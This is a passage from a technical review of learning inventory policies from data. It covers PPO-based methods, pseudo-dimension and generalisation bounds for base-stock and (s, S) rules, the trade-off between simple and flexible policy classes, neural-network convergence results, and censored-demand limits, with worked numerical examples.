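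The experiments don't include PPO with a store of randomly chosen episodes or PPO with the critic penalties alone, so they can't show how much of the remaining gain comes from structure and how much from mixing. Mixing might help by itself. *Enhancing PPO with Trajectory-Aware Hybrid Policies* (2025) adds a store of past runs to PPO without using any policy shape. Each update uses the run with the best return and some randomly chosen ones. This method also aims to combine steady training with reuse of data.

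In the 40-sensor test, plain PPO's critic became fully monotone on its own after about 1,000 episodes, while SUDO-DRL's did so very quickly. PPO's convexity score stayed below 80 and its actor score below 75, while SUDO-DRL reached full marks on both. Chen and Liu offer these scores as evidence for structure and consider PPO's lower scores a likely key reason for its higher error.

The monotonicity penalty can explain little of the final difference, since PPO learned monotonicity without it in the first tenth of training. The convexity score is a doubtful measure of quality, because the true value function can fail the convexity test. The actor score is the most convincing of the three, because the channel property holds for any number of sensors. But SUDO-DRL does not penalize its actor for violating that property. The actor improves only through the critic and the selected records, so its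 high score could just as easily be a result of better training as a cause of it.

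## Learning theory for inventory rules: how much data a simple shape saves

SUDO-DRL's tests couldn't separate the effect of a known shape from the effects of other changes made at the same time. Learning theory can do this in principle, because it compares classes of rules trained on the same data. In *VC Theory for Inventory Policies*, Xie, Ma and Xin (2024) apply it to base-stock rules, (s, S) rules and some related rules. They study how far a rule's performance on its training data can differ from its expected performance on new data, and how that difference depends on the rule's class.

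### Good results by luck

Each unit left over costs the shop 4 a day, and each waiting customer costs it 12. If we ignore the purchase price and assume that deliveries are immediate and demand is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 20, the best target stock level is 15, which costs 30 a day on average.

A shopkeeper who doesn't know the distribution has a record of five days, with demands of 5, 7, 8, 10 and 11.

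| Target | Average cost on the five recorded days | Expected cost on new days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.4 | 40 |
| 15 | 27.2 | 30 |

A target of 10 is the cheapest on the record, so the shopkeeper chooses it and pays 40 a day from then on. The *generalisation error* of a rule is the gap between its daily cost on the record and its daily cost afterwards, which is 29.6 for the target of 10 and 2.8 for the target of 15. Training favours rules that look much cheaper on the record than they turn out to be, so theorists try to bound the largest gap in the whole class. A richer class is more likely to contain a rule that fits the record by chance.

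### Counting what a base-stock rule can fit

The *pseudo-dimension* measures how rich a class of policies is. Suppose each of several demand histories has a cost limit. The class *shatters* the histories if it contains a policy for every possible combination of met and missed limits. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of histories that the class can shatter with suitably chosen limits.

For example, suppose demand is 4 every day in history A and 7 every day in history B, and both limits are 12 a day.

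| Target | Daily cost on A | Daily cost on B | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 60 | Neither |
| 4 | 0 | 36 | A only |
| 7 | 12 | 0 | Both |
| 9 | 20 | 8 | B only |

All four combinations occur, so base-stock rules have a pseudo-dimension of at least 2, but it can't be 3. If the shop starts at or below its target, a base-stock rule brings the stock back to the target every evening, so the cost of a history is an average of daily costs that are each convex in the target. The average is also convex, so the targets that meet a given limit form a single interval. Three histories give three intervals with six end points. As the target rises from very low to very high, the combination changes at most six times, and it starts and ends with no limit met. At most six different combinations can therefore occur, fewer than the eight needed to shatter three histories.

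The argument does not depend on the length of the histories. A base-stock rule has the same pseudo-dimension over a week as over a year, so a longer horizon does not make overfitting easier.

### Two numbers, and then one number per day

An (s, S) rule has one more parameter, and here the horizon does matter. After each order, the shop waits until the demand since that order reaches the gap Δ = S − s. With daily demands of 3, 4, 2 and 5, a gap of 7 means ordering after days 2 and 4, while a gap of 8 means ordering only after day 3. A small change in Δ can therefore shift every later order, and training can pick a gap whose order dates happen to work well for the recorded demands.

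The order dates shift only when Δ passes the total demand of some run of consecutive days. A history of T days has T(T + 1)/2 such runs, which is 4,095 for 90 days. Between two neighbouring totals the order dates are fixed and the cost is convex in S, so the interval argument applies again. With 22 histories of 90 days, this gives at most about 3.96 million combinations. Shattering requires 2²² (about 4.19 million), so the pseudo-dimension is at most 21. The same count gives at most 14 for 9 days and 29 for 900 days, so a horizon ten times as long adds only seven or eight. The bound grows with the logarithm of T.

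A shop could also set a different target for each of the T days in the horizon, and the pseudo-dimension is then at least T. For example, suppose the shop can choose a target of 1 or 2 for each of 90 days. If demand is 1.25, both targets cost 3, because a target of 1 leaves the shop a quarter of a unit short and a target of 2 leaves three quarters of a unit over. If demand is 1, a target of 1 costs nothing and a target of 2 costs 4. Take 90 histories, where demand in history i is 1 on day i and 1.25 on every other day. The cost of history i then depends only on the target for day i. The shop can set the 90 targets independently, so the class shatters all 90 histories.

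The policies pass or miss the limits by tiny amounts, however, because a difference of 4 on one day changes the average daily cost over 90 days by only 0.044. The *fat-shattering dimension* excludes such cases by requiring the policies to pass or miss each limit by at least a margin γ. With γ = 0.1, each history in this construction needs five special days, so only 18 histories fit into 90 days. Over 900 days, each history needs 45 special days, so only 20 fit.

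The number of parameters is a poor guide to overfitting, and a policy with 90 daily targets need not overfit much more than a policy with one. This is easiest to show when the stock never starts a day above that day's target. The policy's generalisation error is then the average of 90 daily errors, each of which depends on one target. Averaged over possible records, the largest error in the class is therefore no greater than the average of the largest daily errors. The general case is harder because stock left over from a high target can exceed the next day's lower one, so one day's error can depend on earlier targets. Xie and colleagues conclude that the class with T targets has a generalisation error comparable to that of the (s, S) class, which has only two parameters.

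The margin argument requires costs to change gradually with the targets. A fixed ordering charge violates this condition because a tiny increase in a target can trigger an order and add the whole charge.

### What a bound says for 100 and 10,000 histories

A standard theorem turns the pseudo-dimension d into a guarantee. Suppose the N training histories are independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones, and no policy can cost more than M a day. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the class has an expected cost that exceeds its training cost by at most

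M · √( 2d · ln(eN/d) / N ) + M · √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

The table shows this limit as a share of M, with δ = 5%.

| Training histories | Base-stock, any horizon (d = 2) | (s, S), 90 days (d = 21) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57% | 116% |
| 10,000 | 7.4% | 19% |

With 100 histories, the (s, S) guarantee is uninformative because its limit is at least M, which no cost can exceed. With 10,000 histories, its limit is about two and a half times the base-stock limit. Both limits shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so halving either one takes about four times as much data, or slightly more.

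The bounds are very loose. In the example shop, demand never exceeds 20, so M is 240 and the base-stock bound for 100 histories is 136 a day, although the best target costs only 30. If each history is a single day, the daily cost at the best target is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60, so its average over 100 histories typically differs from the expected cost by about 1.7. Even at a target of zero, where costs vary most, the typical error is about 7, a twentieth of the bound.

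One reason is that the theorem must hold for the worst possible distribution. Xie and colleagues allow any distribution over demand sequences and don't assume that days are independent, so a history counts as one observation however long it is. That is right if each product sells the same amount every day, because the other 89 days of a 90-day history then add no information, but it is pessimistic for a shop whose days vary independently. *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand* (2026) proves that its own worst-case guarantees depend on the horizon, the costs and the amount of usable data in the best possible way, up to logarithmic factors and for large enough samples. It describes its lower bounds as the first of their kind for learning inventory policies over several periods.

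The bounds are thus more useful for comparing classes than for deciding how much data to buy.

### When the wrong shape wins

Liao and colleagues use a standard decomposition to explain why their restricted network beat the plain one on perishable goods. The extra cost of a learned policy, compared with the best policy of any kind, is at most the sum of

- the *approximation error*, which is the extra cost of the best policy in the class
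- twice the largest generalisation error in the class, in either direction.

Restricting the policy class can raise approximation error, which is the gap between the best policy in the class and the optimal policy, and lower estimation error, which comes from choosing a policy using limited data. More data shrinks only the estimation error, so a restriction that excludes the best policy may help when data is scarce but will do worse than the unrestricted class once there is enough data.

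In the example shop, each history covers an ordinary day, with demand between 0 and 20, and a busy day, with demand between 2 and 22. The best targets are 15 and 17. A shopkeeper can learn a separate target for each day or a single target for both, though a single target can't be best on both days.

Missing the best target by e units costs an extra 0.4e² a day. A target learned from N ordinary days has a squared error of about 75/N, so using separate targets costs an extra 30/N a day. The best single target is 16, which is one unit off on both kinds of day and so costs an extra 0.4 a day however much data there is. A single target learned from the data uses twice as many observations, so its squared error around 16 is only about 37/N, which adds 14.8/N a day.

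| Histories | Extra cost, one target | Extra cost, two targets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.88 | 3.00 |
| 38 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The single target performs better only with fewer than 38 histories. These are large-sample formulas, so the first row is only approximate. The threshold depends on how wrong the shape is. If the busy day were four units busier instead of two, the permanent loss would be 1.6 a day and the threshold would be around ten histories.

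The crossing also depends on how much information the extra observations add. If sales on the busy day are always exactly two units higher than on the ordinary day, the second day adds little information. The single target's learning cost then rises to about 26/N, and the crossing again falls to ten histories.

The extra cost in this example falls as 1/N, much faster than the 1/√N rate in the general bounds, because the cost is flat near the best target. A crossing point calculated from the bounds alone would therefore be at far too large an N, and anyone relying on it would keep using the simple class after it had stopped being the better choice.

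Xie and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations. With little data, a simpler class of inventory rules can do better than a more complex one, even though the simpler class is suboptimal. They call this "learning less is more".

The experiments of Liao and colleagues are consistent with this theory. They point out that a full year may yield only a few hundred ordering observations per item, and that older records become less useful as products change. They prove their result for a simplified case, durable goods with immediate delivery, where raising stock to a target is optimal. Restricting the network to such policies then adds no approximation error and lowers the generalisation error. For perishable goods the restriction excludes the best policy, but the target network still performed better than the plain network on the synthetic data, and its costs varied less between the 20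 simulated data sets. With correlated demand and fixed delivery times, the standard deviation of its costs was 1.35, against 2.08 for the plain network.

They then multiplied every order by a single factor chosen on the training data. This works because doubling all demands and all orders exactly doubles the total cost, so a policy with the right pattern may still be wrong in scale. The factor cut the average cost by a further 0.8% to 3.3%, and one extra parameter adds little risk of overfitting.

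A forecast followed by a conventional ordering rule, which is even less flexible, also beat the plain network in the three harder settings, but lost to it when demand was independent from day to day. This method also gets its forecasts differently, so its class of ordering rules may not be the only reason for these results.

### What an unrestricted network reaches with ample data

On the other side of the trade-off, Chen and Dang (2026), in *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization*, prove that a network can approach the best policy even when that policy jumps. Their example is a retiree with $1 million who each year withdraws between $35,000 and $60,000 and divides the rest between a risky and a safe asset. The objective adds expected total withdrawals over 30 years to the average final balance in the worst 5% of cases. The best withdrawal rule is close to a threshold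 policy, with the minimum withdrawal at low wealth and the maximum at high wealth. The network's output layer keeps withdrawals and portfolio shares within their limits but does not impose a threshold.

A smooth network cannot reproduce a jump exactly. The proof assumes that, under the best policy, wealth lands exactly on a jump with probability zero. Wealth is then rarely close to a jump, and the network can be accurate everywhere else. Because next year's wealth depends continuously on this year's wealth and decisions, small errors stay small from year to year, and so does the error in the objective. A law of large numbers shows that the average over the training paths approaches the true expectation for a network of any given size.

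The theorem guarantees that for any tolerance there is a large enough network, and for each such network a large enough number of paths, but it gives no formula for either. It also assumes that training finds the best possible weights and that the objective is continuous. The second assumption excludes the shop with a fixed ordering charge.

Chen and Dang trained networks with two hidden layers of five units and repeated each setting 100 times. The table shows the average objective value in thousands of dollars, where higher is better. A fine-grid numerical solution gives 1,605.22.

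| Training paths | Value on the training paths | Value on 2.56 million new paths | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,560 | 1,629.41 | 1,589.35 | 40.06 |
| 25,600 | 1,609.38 | 1,604.41 | 4.97 |
| 256,000 | 1,607.87 | 1,606.06 | 1.81 |

With 2,560 paths, the networks appear to beat the best possible policy by 1.5% but are actually about 1% worse. With 25,600 paths, they are only about 0.05% worse, so a built-in threshold could improve the result very little. The last value on new paths is slightly above the grid solution, which is itself an approximation. Chen and Dang also plotted the withdrawal rule of a network trained on 256,000 paths. The rule has nearly the right threshold, smoothed over a narrow band.

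The last step of the table needs some caution because, in another test, the same network size trained on 256,000 paths averaged only 1,600.76 on the same number of new paths. That test used one fixed training set and varied only the starting weights, which should have made the results less scattered, but their standard deviation was about 20 times as large. The training procedure probably differed in some unreported way. The two averages differ by 5.3, more than the whole gain from 25,600 to 256,000 paths, so at these sizes the quality of training matters more than the amount of data.

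The network's task is also easy compared with typical inventory problems, because its only inputs are the year and current wealth, and a simulator can supply as many training paths as needed. A retailer with a few hundred real histories can't choose the option in the third row of the table.

### Networks and records that the theory doesn't cover

The guarantees for inventory rules depend on the size of the policy class, and many of the methods in the earlier cases don't change the class. A shape penalty only discourages some settings of the weights. A theorem for the penalised networks of Maggiar and colleagues would have to measure how much policies with a small penalty can still vary. In the Favorita test, the penalty helped less as the number of training products increased. This looks like the trade-off above, but the theory wouldn't cover that test, because it assumes that new histories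 come from the same distribution as the training histories, and an earthquake violates this assumption.

Alibaba's network can undo the formula that remaps its action, so any bound based on the class of possible policies is the same with and without the formula. The gains in Alibaba's experiments must therefore come from where training starts and which policies it finds first. Xie and colleagues suggest that putting target levels and total inventory into a black-box learner can help, but their theorems don't prove this for such a network. The theorems better fit the stricter design of Liao and colleagues, because a target that ignores the stock does exclude policies.

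Xie and colleagues also study the classical problem without features such as forecasts, promotions or product categories. Features make the class of policies much richer. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of 190 features, as many as Alibaba's network receives, and the features stay fixed during each history. Extending the interval argument to 190 weights gives a pseudo-dimension of up to almost 900, compared with 2 for a single target. With 50,000 histories, the formula above then allows a gap of about 43% of the largest possible cost. A deep network has far more freedom than a weighted sum, so a bound of this kind would be even looser.

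Missing demand data can matter more than any of the factors above. The calculations so far assume that the shop knows past demand, but sales records show only what it sold. If it opened with five units and sold all five, demand may have been 5 or 50. *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand* therefore measures data by both the number of records and their coverage, the share that are informative enough. *Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (2026) shows that in one setting with lost sales and raw sales logs, no finite number of records is enough for every demand distribution. A simple policy class doesn't solve this problem, because the records lack the information needed to choose even a single target. The shop would have to hold more stock for a while to find out how much it could sell.
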